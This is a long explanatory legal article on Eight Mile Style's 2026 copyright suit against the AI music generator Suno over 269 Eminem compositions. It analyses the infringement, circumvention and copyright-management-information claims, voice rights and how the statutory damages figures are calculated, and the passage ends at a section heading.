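# Eight Mile Style's copyright suit against Suno over 269 Eminem compositions

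## The parties, the songs and the filing

In November 2026 Eight Mile Style, a Michigan music publisher, sued the artificial intelligence company Suno for copyright infringement in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Eight Mile Style controls the composition rights, which cover music and lyrics as written, in much of the early work of the rapper Eminem (Marshall Mathers). The suit covers 269 compositions, according to The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026). Suno sells a service that generates complete songs from written requests. The publisher alleges that Suno copied the compositions without permission to train the AI behind that service, and that users can now generate songs that imitate them.

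Rights holders had been suing Suno for more than two years by then. The largest record labels, including Universal, Sony and Warner, sued on 24 June 2024 over the use of their recordings in training, according to *Justice v. Suno First Am Complaint Sept 22 2025* (2025), a complaint on behalf of independent artists who have also sued the company. The Eight Mile Style suit is much newer, and its claims about Suno's conduct are allegations. When The Express Tribune reported the suit on 7 November in *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026), it noted that Eight Mile Style had not yet established any infringement.

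### Eight Mile Style and Eminem

The Bass Brothers, the production team behind Eminem's early records, co-founded Eight Mile Style, according to American Songwriter's *Eminem’s Publishing Company Sues Meta for $109 Million Over Copyright Infringement*. A songwriter who signs with a publisher typically transfers all or part of the copyright in the songs in return for a share of the income from them. The publisher then licenses people who want to record a song, stream it, print its lyrics or use it in a film. It collects the fees and can sue those who use the song without a licence.

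A second company, Martin Affiliated, joined Eight Mile Style in its 2025 suit against Meta. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), describes the two plaintiffs as owning and administering the compositions in that case. Martin Affiliated is also a plaintiff against Suno, according to Hetzscholdt's Substack post *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (2026). ChatGPT-6 wrote the post's analysis, so this claim deserves less confidence than one from an ordinary press report. It is consistent with the plural "publishers" in an Italian news item, Zazoom's *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026).

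American Songwriter describes the catalogue as Eminem's early music, and the best-known songs in the suit fit that description. The Source lists "The Real Slim Shady" and "Stan", both from 2000, and "Without Me", "Till I Collapse" and "Lose Yourself", all from 2002. Eminem has kept recording since then, so the catalogue holds only part of his work.

Eminem wrote and performed the songs, but he is not a plaintiff. The Express Tribune states this directly, though some coverage has blurred the point. A subheading in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) says the rapper himself is suing. A company that owns the copyright in a composition can sue in its own name, without the performer's participation or approval. Eminem stayed out of Eight Mile Style's suit against Meta as well. When news of that suit broke in May 2025, he issued a statement distancing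 himself from it, according to The IPKat's *Eight Mile Style sues Meta for Shady-ness of Eminem’s early catalogue* (2025). His absence has little bearing on the strength of the publisher's copyright claim, but Eight Mile Style's filings can't be taken as his own views on AI.

### Suno and how a music generator works

Suno is a Massachusetts company that turns written descriptions of songs into audio files. A user might describe the genre, mood and subject, and the resulting song has instruments and usually a singing or rapping voice. Many users pay a monthly fee, according to *Poseidon v Suno* (2026), a complaint in another copyright case against the company. The Source reports that Suno blocks requests that name an artist, but Eight Mile Style alleges that users can get around this by describing the artist's style.

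The service depends on a model, a program that has extracted patterns from a very large body of existing music. Suno has admitted in court that it built its models by showing a program millions of sound recordings to derive statistical insights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Developers of such systems generally convert each recording into a long series of numbers and pair it with text, such as its lyrics or a description of its style. The program then tries to predict or reconstruct pieces of the audio. After each attempt, an automatic procedure compares the result with the real recording and slightly adjusts the program's internal settings to bring the next attempt closer. Over an enormous number of adjustments, the settings come to reflect regularities such as how a drum pattern tends to continue, how a voice shapes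 a syllable, and which sounds usually go with the word "rap". To make a song, the trained model uses those regularities to generate new audio that fits the user's text and any lyrics. It does not look up a stored song and play it back, but models can retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, especially passages that occur many times in the training material. Copying can therefore happen both when the company collects and processes the music and when the model produces a song for a user (an output).

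### Two copyrights in one song

The publisher's rights in "Lose Yourself" cover the composition, meaning its words and music, but not the sound recording. Eminem wrote the song with Jeff Bass, one of the Bass Brothers, and the keyboardist Luis Resto for the 2002 film *8 Mile*. The track played on the radio is a sound recording, one fixed performance of the composition, with its own copyright. A record label usually holds that copyright. Interscope, part of Universal Music Group, released the record with Eminem's own label, Shady.

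Some uses of a song involve both rights, and others involve only one. Another rapper who performs "Lose Yourself" on stage uses the composition but not the recording. A film producer who wants the original track in a scene needs permission from both owners, and either can refuse. The composition may also have several owners, because each writer can have a different publisher. "Stan", for example, takes its chorus from the singer Dido's "Thank You", and Dido shares the writing credit.

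Every recording of a song contains the composition, so anyone who copies an audio file of "Lose Yourself" copies both the recording and the composition. A publisher that owns no recordings can therefore sue over an AI company's use of them. Copying the song's lyrics from a website also copies part of the composition, even though no recording is involved. Eight Mile Style alleges both kinds of copying.

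The division of ownership has also shaped who sues Suno over what. The major labels' cases against AI companies mainly concern sound recordings, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review, while the independent artists in the *Justice* case assert rights in both their recordings and their compositions. Eight Mile Style's suit is about compositions, so a licence or settlement between Suno and a label over recordings would not by itself resolve the publisher's claims, since a label cannot grant rights in a composition that someone else controls.

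### The count of 269

Eight Mile Style's last suit against a technology company, Meta, concerned 243 compositions, according to both Loeb & Loeb and the Los Angeles Times' *Meta sued by Eminem’s publishing company over alleged copyright infringement* (2025). The Suno suit covers 26 more. The accounts of the two cases do not explain the difference, so any explanation is a guess. The publisher may have registered more songs with the US Copyright Office in the meantime, which owners of American works must generally do before they can sue. It may have left songs out of the Meta case because it had not found them on Meta's platforms. Or the two lists may treat remixes and alternative versions differently.

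The catalogue may not consist entirely of Eminem's songs. Loeb & Loeb write that Eminem recorded "many" of the 243, while the Los Angeles Times says he recorded all of them, so the usual press shorthand, "269 Eminem compositions", may be slightly imprecise. The number matters because the damages Eight Mile Style seeks depend on how many works Suno infringed.

### The filing and the amended complaint

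The suit was very probably filed on 6 November 2026. Hetzscholdt gives that date and the case number 3:26-cv-13399, and The Express Tribune reported the suit the next day. Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno in the same court on the same day, according to So. The Presley and Eminem cases are separate lawsuits, as Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* makes clear, though news reports often treat them together. The Presley plaintiffs list 859 works and also sue under a Tennessee statute over the imitation of Presley's voice. Neither that list nor the voice claims are part of the Eminem case.

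Eight Mile Style amended its complaint within about two weeks. US court rules let a plaintiff do this once without the judge's permission early in a case, and the new version normally replaces the old one. Reports of the amended complaint from 22 and 23 November differ on what the publisher added. Klein (2026), in *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*, describes 108 further tracks that Suno allegedly used for training. Zazoom describes 108 examples of songs that Suno generated, with lyrics or musical elements traceable to 26 of the publisher's works.

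Zazoom's version is the more likely one. Had the publisher added 108 compositions to its list, the total would have risen to 377 and a demand calculated per work should have risen with it, yet Klein reports that the sum sought stayed where it was. The 108 items make better sense as evidence about songs already in the suit, which leaves the count at 269. (The 26 works in Zazoom's report happen to match the difference between 269 and 243. Nothing in the coverage connects the two figures.)

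Klein also reports that in its new filing, the publisher calls Suno's public denials of infringement "false". Suno did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the original suit, according to The Express Tribune, but it has stated its general position in other cases. On 20 October 2026, in its answer to a second suit by the record labels, Suno denied that it had collected training audio unlawfully and pleaded fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. PayAuthors, which summarised the answer, noted that the court had not ruled on Suno's arguments. That answer does not address Eight Mile Style's suit, and Suno could raise additional defences to a claim over compositions.

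The labels' second suit is in federal court in Massachusetts, Suno's home state, before Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, but Eight Mile Style sued in Northern California. Federal law lets a defendant ask to move a case to another district where the plaintiff could have sued, for the convenience of the parties and witnesses, and the judge can consider similar cases already under way there. A trial judge in Northern California must follow the precedents of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, while a judge in Massachusetts must follow those of the First Circuit. If the two appeals courts interpreted fair use differently, the same facts about Suno's training could lead to different results, unless the Supreme Court resolved the difference.

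## What a music publisher can claim, and what this suit leaves out

Eight Mile Style reportedly makes three claims, all under federal law. It alleges that Suno infringed its copyrights directly, bypassed technical locks on copyrighted works (circumvention), and removed or altered data identifying the songs, their writers or their owners (copyright management information). This list comes from an AI-written analysis by Hetzscholdt that needs confirming. A Korean news report, 송 (2026), *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다*, also mentions the claim over copyright management information. The $47.7 million total that Klein gives matches the statutory maximum for 269 works under all three claims. Each claim concerns a different act by Suno, so the publisher could win one and lose another.

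### Direct infringement

To prove direct infringement, a plaintiff must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work without permission. It doesn't have to show that the defendant meant to infringe, though intent affects the size of an award. The copyright owner's exclusive rights that matter most here are the rights to reproduce the work and to make derivative works, which are new works based on it, such as a translation or a new arrangement.

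Downloading a recording of "Stan" copies the composition too, and preparing the file for training usually makes further copies. The publisher has to prove that Suno copied its songs this way and then overcome Suno's fair use defence, but it does not need to find a generated song that resembles "Stan". In the *Justice* case, the independent artists' suit in Massachusetts, Suno did not ask the judge to dismiss the equivalent claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist’s proposed class action against Suno*.

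A claim over generated songs requires the publisher to show that a particular output is substantially similar to the protected parts of a particular composition. Some early plaintiffs in AI cases tried to avoid this comparison by arguing that everything a model produces derives from its training material and is therefore a derivative work. In its motion to dismiss part of the *Justice* complaint, Suno (2025) pointed out that judges had rejected this argument in suits against Stability AI, Meta and OpenAI. All three rulings came from the Northern District of California, where Eight Mile Style has sued. Trial judges there do not bind one another, but the publisher would be unwise to depend on this argument.

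Courts have disagreed on how much detail a complaint about outputs needs. The *Justice* plaintiffs listed about 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs but none that resembled their own. They also cited remarks by Suno's chief executive about the model's ability to replicate real artists' songs. Judge Saylor ruled on 20 August 2026 that this was enough to proceed, since a model that had imitated other songs had plausibly imitated theirs too. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit by musician* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York had dismissed a similar claim by the musician in *Justice* against Udio, a competing music generator, because the complaint lacked specifics. He gave the plaintiffs 30 days to add them.

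The forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026), in *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It*, objects to Saylor's inference. A famous song appears in training material many times, in covers, karaoke tracks and lessons, so a model may reproduce it without being able to reproduce an obscure country record. The objection is weaker against Eight Mile Style, whose catalogue includes some of the best-known songs in rap and whose amended complaint reportedly connects generated songs to 26 of its works. For the other works in the suit, the publisher may have to rely on the copies Suno made while collecting training data and training its model.

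A Suno user types a request, and Suno's system produces the audio. Direct infringement requires that the defendant itself did the copying, so Suno could argue that the user was responsible for any infringing output. Plaintiffs can guard against this argument by adding a claim of secondary liability, which in some circumstances holds a company responsible for other people's infringement. Music publishers added one in their Northern California suit against the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge allowed their claim of vicarious liability, a form of secondary liability that depends on the defendant profiting from infringement it could have stopped. The publishers had alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user requested their lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Reports of the Eight Mile Style suit mention no secondary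 claim.

### Circumvention

The circumvention claim concerns only how Suno collected the files. Section 1201 of US copyright law bars people from getting past a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Hellerstein (2026) explained in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, issued in Sony's case against Udio, that a plaintiff must prove that such a measure existed and that the defendant circumvented it. A measure controls access if a person normally has to supply information or go through a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing it can mean decrypting the work or bypassing the measure.

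Section 1201 distinguishes access controls, such as a password that keeps non-subscribers out of a film service, from copy controls, such as a feature that lets subscribers watch a film but stops them saving it. It bans the sale of tools for defeating either kind, but it bans circumvention itself only for access controls. YouTube lets anyone play most of its music without paying, and it uses a "rolling cipher" to stop outside programs from downloading the files. Udio argued that the cipher was therefore a copy control, which it could lawfully get past.

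The record companies replied that one measure can be both, and compared the cipher to the encryption on DVDs. Courts have held that breaking DVD encryption violates the ban even though anyone who buys the disc may watch it. One decision the companies cited, *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), came from the Ninth Circuit, so the judge in the Eight Mile Style case will have to follow it or explain why YouTube is different. Hellerstein allowed Sony's claim to continue but left the classification open because he needed more facts about how the cipher works. Saylor did much the same in two cases against Suno in August 2026. Neither judge has decided that Suno or Udio broke the law by downloading from YouTube.

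This claim concerns how Suno obtained the files, so it could survive even if a court finds that training on them was fair use. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played a computer game automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that circumventing an access control can be unlawful without any copyright infringement.

Suno could also argue that Eight Mile Style can't sue over circumvention, because only a "person injured" by it can. In its September 2026 answer to the major labels' first suit, Suno (2026) denied that the labels met that description. It could say the same of a publisher, which owns neither YouTube nor the recordings. Eight Mile Style could reply that each locked file contained its composition as well as the recording, and that the lock protected both.

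If Suno copied lyrics from an open website that used only a robots.txt file to deter automated programs, the publisher would probably need to rely on its ordinary copyright claim. The file lists pages that such programs should leave alone, but it does not block them. According to Sookman, a New York judge ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that ignoring such a file is not circumvention.

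### Removal of copyright management information

Copyright management information includes a song's title, its writers' names and the name of its copyright owner, when these accompany a copy of the work. Section 1202 bars people from intentionally removing or altering this information without permission, and from distributing copies when they know that someone has removed it. In either case, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that its conduct would cause, enable or conceal infringement.

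The claim mostly concerns what happens between collection and training. Suppose a developer downloads a song with its title and writers' names attached, then saves only the audio. The publisher would have to prove that the download included this information, that the developer deliberately removed it, and that the developer had reason to expect infringement as a result. A plaintiff can also point to an output that repeats a song without its credits, but it is less clear that anything has been removed, because the model has produced a new file that never carried them.

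In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), the Ninth Circuit made the knowledge requirement hard to satisfy. Photographers sued a company whose software stripped identifying data from their pictures of houses for sale, and lost because they could not show that the company knew, or should have known, that the missing data would help anyone infringe. Eight Mile Style will need evidence of what Suno's staff knew about the data they discarded, and Suno holds most of that evidence.

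Rulings on claims about copyright management information in AI cases have been mixed. In early 2025 a New York judge dismissed The New York Times' removal claim against OpenAI but kept those of two other groups of news plaintiffs, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI* (2025). The same judge dismissed every claim that OpenAI or Microsoft had distributed works with the information removed. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the court where Eight Mile Style sued, dismissed Getty Images' claim about such information against Stability AI but allowed Getty to amend it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). She let the rest of Getty's suit continue. Eight Mile Style's claim about copyright management information looks like the most vulnerable of its three to early dismissal.

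### Why compositions matter: section 114(b)

A record label can sue Suno for copying its recordings into a training set, but it has much more trouble suing over a new song that merely sounds like one of them. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act says that the rights in a sound recording do not cover another recording made up entirely of independently recorded sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A studio band can therefore imitate a hit's guitar tone, tempo and singing as closely as it likes without infringing the label's copyright, but it would infringe if it copied a few seconds of the actual track.

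No such limit applies to compositions. If the studio band records its own version of "Lose Yourself", it needs a licence for the composition, even though every sound is new and even if the singer, tempo or instruments are different. US law makes these licences readily available for covers of released songs, but the band still has to pay the publisher.

Suno relied on section 114(b) in August 2025, when it asked Saylor to dismiss the output claim in *Justice*. It argued that an output could infringe a recording only if it contained an actual sample, and that its tool never produces samples because it "exclusively generates new sounds". It cited *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a July 2025 New York ruling on AI-generated voices. The argument depends on the factual claim that the model generates only new sounds. If a model trained on a recording reproduced it almost exactly, a label could answer that the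 result was not independent of the original, even if the software had not pasted in any audio.

A month later, the *Justice* plaintiffs, singer Anthony Justice and his label, amended their complaint. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) added My Heartland Publishing as a plaintiff. With composition rights in the case, section 114(b) could no longer defeat the whole output claim. Saylor allowed that claim to continue in August 2026 and addressed Suno's argument that the plaintiffs had to identify similar outputs. Neither Music Business Worldwide nor Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) reports a decision on section 114(b), and no court appears to have ruled on it in any of the Suno cases.

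Suno notes in its answer to the major labels' first suit that the labels do not appear to allege that its outputs infringe their recordings. The labels instead use the resemblance between outputs and famous records as evidence that Suno trained on those records, an inference Suno rejects.

A German case shows that a rights holder can succeed against Suno without owning any recordings. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court largely ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in its suit against Suno. GEMA sued over six compositions, not the recordings of them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The judgment is not yet final, and because it applies German law, it has no authority in California.

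### Two imagined songs

If a user asked Suno for a slow country ballad and got a woman singing a full verse and chorus of "Lose Yourself" over a steel guitar, the publisher would have a strong claim. The lyrics are part of the composition, and a verse and chorus are a substantial part of the lyrics. The label that owns the original recording would have no claim over this output, because the sounds are new. Suno might still argue fair use or blame the user, particularly if the user had pasted in the lyrics. Suno says its filters stop people from uploading lyrics that match existing works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

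Suppose another user asks for fast, angry Detroit rap with a high, nasal male voice. The result could pass for an unreleased Eminem track from 2002, but its lyrics are new and its backing music matches none of his songs, so the publisher has no claim over it. Section 114(b) again prevents the label from treating the imitation as infringement. Only the country ballad infringes the publisher's rights, even though listeners would probably find this song much more like Eminem.

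The publisher could still use the rap track as evidence that Suno trained on Eminem's records. That would support its claim over the copies made for training, but a general likeness to Eminem would not show which of the 269 compositions Suno had copied.

### Style and flow

Copyright protects the particular way a writer expresses something, but not ideas, methods or styles. Eight Mile Style cannot claim Eminem's dense internal rhymes, abrupt changes of character and dark comedy as a style, nor can it claim his flow, the way he times and stresses syllables against the beat. Other rappers may imitate both. This limit restricts a rap publisher more than the publisher of a sung ballad, because a ballad usually has a melody that listeners can recognise in any voice, while much of what identifies a rap song is its delivery. The publisher's best evidence about Suno's outputs will therefore tend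 to be repeated lyrics, followed by distinctive musical phrases from the backing track.

The boundary between style and expression is not always clear in music. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". A dissenting judge complained that the decision let Gaye's heirs copyright a musical style. Four years later the same court ruled for Katy Perry over "Dark Horse", holding that a simple, repeating eight-note pattern was too commonplace to protect. Eight Mile Style could argue that a Suno output copied a distinctive combination of musical elements, but it would have to identify those elements.

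### Voice, and the claim that is missing

A voice is not part of a composition either, but state law may protect it through the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), another Ninth Circuit case, Ford's advertising agency had permission to use a song that Bette Midler had recorded. When Midler declined to sing it, the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The court held that Midler could sue over the imitation under California law. The agency's permission did not help it, because the song's owner could not license Midler's voice.

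Eight Mile Style is in the position of that song's owner. According to Klein, its amended complaint accuses Suno of stealing Eminem's voice and likeness but makes no separate claim over either. Klein reads the accusation as evidence of what the training produced. No reason has been reported for the lack of a separate claim, but the most likely one is that the publisher has no right to enforce over Eminem's voice or likeness. Eminem is alive and is not a plaintiff, and a publishing agreement over songs does not ordinarily transfer a performer's rights in his voice. Unless the publisher adds such a claim and shows that it holds the right, the court cannot award it damages for vocal imitation.

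In the Elvis Presley suit, Elvis Presley Enterprises does claim exclusive control of the singer's name, image, voice and likeness. It sued together with music publishers that claim rights in compositions. Hetzscholdt reports five claims and a list of 859 works, but other coverage has not confirmed either figure. Three of the claims correspond to Eight Mile Style's. The other two concern Presley's identity, one under Tennessee's traditional right of publicity and one under the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. Not all of the works are Presley songs. Hetzscholdt mentions Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again", which belongs to the composition claims and is unrelated to Presley's voice.

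Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act in March 2024, and it took effect that July. It added voice to a 1984 law that already protected names, photographs and likenesses, and it covers simulated voices as well as real ones, as 송 explains. The Presley plaintiffs reportedly rely on three of its provisions, accusing Suno of exploiting Presley's identity commercially, distributing simulations of his voice, and offering technology that can produce it. The third accusation may be the hardest to prove, because the provision applies to technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Suno can answer that its tool makes many kinds of songs in many voices. The plaintiffs would do better on the other two if they can show that Suno itself supplied recognisable imitations of Presley.

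The right belongs first to the individual and can pass to heirs or to others by agreement, which is how a company can sue over the voice of Elvis Presley, who died in 1977. The Act also lets a record company sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. Owning the publishing rights in a song does not let a company sue in this way. Eminem's label might therefore be able to act for him where his publisher could not, but anyone suing over his voice would first have to show that Tennessee law applied to a Michigan rapper.

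Johnny Cash's estate used the Act in November 2025 to sue Coca-Cola over an advertisement with a tribute singer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). A claim under the Act therefore need not depend on any finding about AI training. 송 lists exceptions for commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and notes that federal copyright law may override a state claim. Judge Hellerstein dismissed the Tennessee consumer protection and common-law claims in the *Justice* suit against Udio because federal copyright law overrode them. A claim about a voice has a better chance of surviving because copyright does not protect a voice.

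Living performers have begun to bring such claims against Suno. The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery are leading a proposed class action based on identity rather than copyright. They allege that Suno accepts musicians' names in requests despite its filters, and that users can get around the filters by putting spaces between the letters. FindLaw explains their theory that entering a name retrieves features of that artist stored in the model. Suno denies the allegations and says that asking for a song in an artist's style is not unlawful, according to 송. Eminem could bring a similar claim in his own name, whatever happens to his publisher's suit.

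## How the damages figure is calculated

News reports variously put the damages Eight Mile Style wants from Suno at $40.35 million, about $41 million and $47.7 million. The publisher is seeking statutory damages, which a court can award within ranges set by law without proof of actual loss. Each total matches the maximum from one or more of those ranges multiplied by 269, the number of compositions in the suit. The totals appear to differ because they cover different numbers of claims.

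### The three totals

A court can award a maximum of $150,000 per infringed work, and can award that maximum only if the infringement was willful, meaning that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. For 269 works, the maximum is $40,350,000, the figure in The Source.

송, relaying a report by the hip-hop site AllHipHop, gives the same multiplication and adds $672,000, for a total of about $41 million. The law allows up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and the added amount is almost exactly 269 × $2,500, or $672,500. With that figure, the total is $41,022,500.

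Klein gives a figure of $47.7 million without a breakdown. The maximum for removing or altering copyright management information is $25,000 per violation, so 269 violations come to $6,725,000. Adding that to the previous sum of $41,022,500 gives $47,747,500.

AllHipHop's report confirms the $150,000 multiplication. The rest is a reconstruction from the statute, and it differs from 송's account, which connects the $672,000 to copyright management information instead of circumvention. The two are easy to confuse because $2,500 is both the maximum for an act of circumvention and the minimum for a violation involving copyright management information. A publisher that asks for the maximum on infringement has no obvious reason to ask for the minimum on another claim, so the $672,000 is probably for circumvention. Klein's total also supports this reading, because without the $672,500 the sum would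 be $47,075,000, which a reporter would round to $47.1 million.

Law360's figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" covers both this suit and the Elvis Presley suit. Hetzscholdt counts 859 works in the Presley case, for which the same formula gives about $152.5 million. The total for the two suits is just over $200 million.

Other music companies use the same maximums. Sony and Warner are seeking up to $150,000 per song and $25,000 per removal of copyright management information from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The publisher Round Hill Music has sued Suno and the data-scraping company Bright Data in the same court as Eight Mile Style. In its complaint, Round Hill multiplies 500 works by $150,000 to reach $75 million on one claim against Bright Data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits*. Round Hill says its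 total could reach $1 billion, but that depends on adding thousands of works to its list. These demands are based on the number of works a plaintiff lists and include no estimate of its losses.

### The statutory ranges

The figures in the press are all maximums, and the court could award far less. The table assumes that Eight Mile Style proves its case for every composition and that the court counts one violation of each kind per composition.

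| Finding | Amount for each | Total for 269 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, minimum | $200 | $53,800 |
| Ordinary infringement, minimum | $750 | $201,750 |
| Ordinary infringement, maximum | $30,000 | $8,070,000 |
| Willful infringement, maximum | $150,000 | $40,350,000 |
| Circumvention | $200 to $2,500 | $53,800 to $672,500 |
| Removal or alteration of copyright management information | $2,500 to $25,000 | $672,500 to $6,725,000 |

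The infringement amounts come from section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, which the legal chapter *Statutory Damages* summarises. The $200 minimum applies only if the defendant proves that it did not know and had no reason to believe that it was infringing. A company that copied famous commercial songs would struggle to prove this.

The other amounts come from section 1203(c). The US government's document archive, govinfo, publishes the text on circumvention, and PolicyRisk summarises both ranges. A court can triple these awards if the defendant commits another violation within three years of a final judgment against it for an earlier one. No such judgment against Suno has been reported. The court can also reduce the awards if the defendant proves that it had no reason to know it was breaking the law.

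If Eight Mile Style won all three claims for all 269 works and received the ordinary minimum on each, it would get $928,050. Most of that would come from the claim over copyright management information, whose minimum is more than three times the minimum for infringement. That claim may be the publisher's weakest, so the low-end total could easily be smaller.

Congress raised the ceiling from $50,000 to $100,000 in 1988 and to $150,000 in December 1999, according to the amendment notes on govinfo.

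### Why the publisher would choose statutory damages

A copyright owner can seek its actual losses and the infringer's profits instead of statutory damages, and it can make that choice any time before final judgment. Poseidon Wave Media, which is also suing Suno, has asked for statutory damages or, alternatively, actual damages and profits, according to Music Business Worldwide.

An award based on Suno's profits could be small, even though the owner initially has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue under the U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources. Suno could point to the millions of other recordings it used. If it had made $100 million in profit from a model trained on two million recordings, including 269 of Eight Mile Style's songs, and a court divided the profit equally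 among the recordings, the publisher would receive $13,450.

A court would not have to divide the money equally. The publisher could argue that famous songs contributed more than obscure ones, or it could claim the licence fee that Suno should have paid. Either approach would require evidence about how the model uses particular songs or what AI companies pay for them. Statutory damages make most of that evidence unnecessary, and even the ordinary minimum for 269 works is 15 times the equal share in this example.

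### Willfulness

The maximum for infringement falls from $40.35 million to $8.07 million if the publisher cannot prove willfulness. Suno's best defense against a finding of willfulness is probably that it believed its copying was fair use. In *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant does not infringe willfully if it reasonably and in good faith believes its use is lawful, even if it continues after the owner complains. When Suno built its first models, no appeals court had decided whether training a music generator was fair use, so Suno can argue that its belief was at least reasonable.

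Plaintiffs already have some evidence on the other side. Poseidon's complaint cites Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, who told Rolling Stone in 2024 that lawsuits from record labels were "the risk we had to underwrite". He added that he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with label deals. These remarks suggest that people around Suno expected it to be sued. They are weaker evidence that Suno thought it would lose, since a company can expect a lawsuit and still believe it is acting legally. Internal messages from the people who collected the music would be more useful to the publisher.

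A finding of willfulness would raise the most Eight Mile Style could receive to $150,000 per song, but the jury could still award as little as $750.

### One award for each work

A plaintiff gets one statutory award for each work a defendant infringed, however many times the defendant copied it. The Source reports allegations that Suno took tracks and lyrics from platforms including YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. If Suno copied "Lose Yourself" from all three, made more copies for training and then generated a thousand songs containing its chorus, the maximum statutory award for that composition would still be $150,000.

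New versions of a model do not add awards either. In its complaint against Anthropic, Round Hill treats each model release as a new act of copying, Music Business Worldwide reports. Even if a court accepted that theory against Suno, Eight Mile Style could not collect a separate award for each release in the same suit. A jury could still choose a higher amount within the range because of repeated copying.

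The rule also helps the publisher, because one unlawful copy of a composition is enough for an award. But the publisher still needs evidence of copying for every song. When Eight Mile Style sued Meta, Meta complained that the publisher had given details for only two of the 243 songs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Moves to Toss ‘Litigious’ Eminem Publisher’s Copyright Case* (2025). Suno could make a similar objection. If the publisher could prove infringement of only the 26 works that its amended complaint reportedly connects to outputs, the maximum award for infringement would be $3.9 million.

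### Songs from the same album

Section 504(c) treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an album is a compilation and allowed only one statutory damages award per album, even though each song had its own copyright. Under that approach, if Eight Mile Style's 269 compositions came from 30 albums, the maximum for infringement would drop from $40.35 million to $4.5 million.

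To decide what counts as a separate work, the Ninth Circuit asks whether each item has independent economic value. In *Columbia Pictures Television v. Krypton Broadcasting* (1997), it allowed separate awards for individual episodes of television series, even though stations licensed each series as a whole. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about property photographs, it said that independent economic value is relevant but not decisive.

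Eight Mile Style should do well under this test. Listeners can stream "Stan" without the rest of *The Marshall Mathers LP*, and a film producer can license "Lose Yourself" alone. The publisher also deals in individual compositions, while a record label puts the album together. Even the Second Circuit limited its album rule in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), where it allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had also released individually.

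The statute also treats the parts of a derivative work as one work, so if the list includes both a song and a remix based on it, Suno could argue that the two qualify for only one award. Each time this argument succeeded, the total would fall by up to $150,000.

### Registration dates

Section 412 of the Copyright Act can rule out statutory damages for a particular song. To claim them for a published work, the owner must normally have registered the copyright before the infringement began. An owner who registers within three months of publication can also claim them for infringement that began before registration. An owner who registers too late can still sue for actual damages and the infringer's profits but cannot recover lawyers' fees under the Act.

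Most of Eight Mile Style's songs were released long before Suno existed. The publisher controls Eminem's music from 1995 to 2005, according to the Florida television station WFTV. If it registered the songs around the time of their release, section 412 will not affect them. The section could affect any songs that the publisher registered recently, perhaps in preparation for litigation.

The Suno list has 26 more compositions than the Meta list. If the publisher registered these only after suing Meta in May 2025, and Suno had already copied them, the publisher would lose up to $3.9 million in statutory damages. Later copying probably would not restore those damages, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008) that the first act in a continuing series of infringements determines when the infringement began. Training a new model on the same songs might count as part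 of that series. Reports of the suit do not give the registration dates, so this reduction is only a possibility.

Section 412 concerns damages for infringement and does not limit awards for circumvention under section 1203. The publisher could therefore be ineligible for statutory damages for infringement of a late-registered song and still seek them for circumvention.

### Songs with several owners

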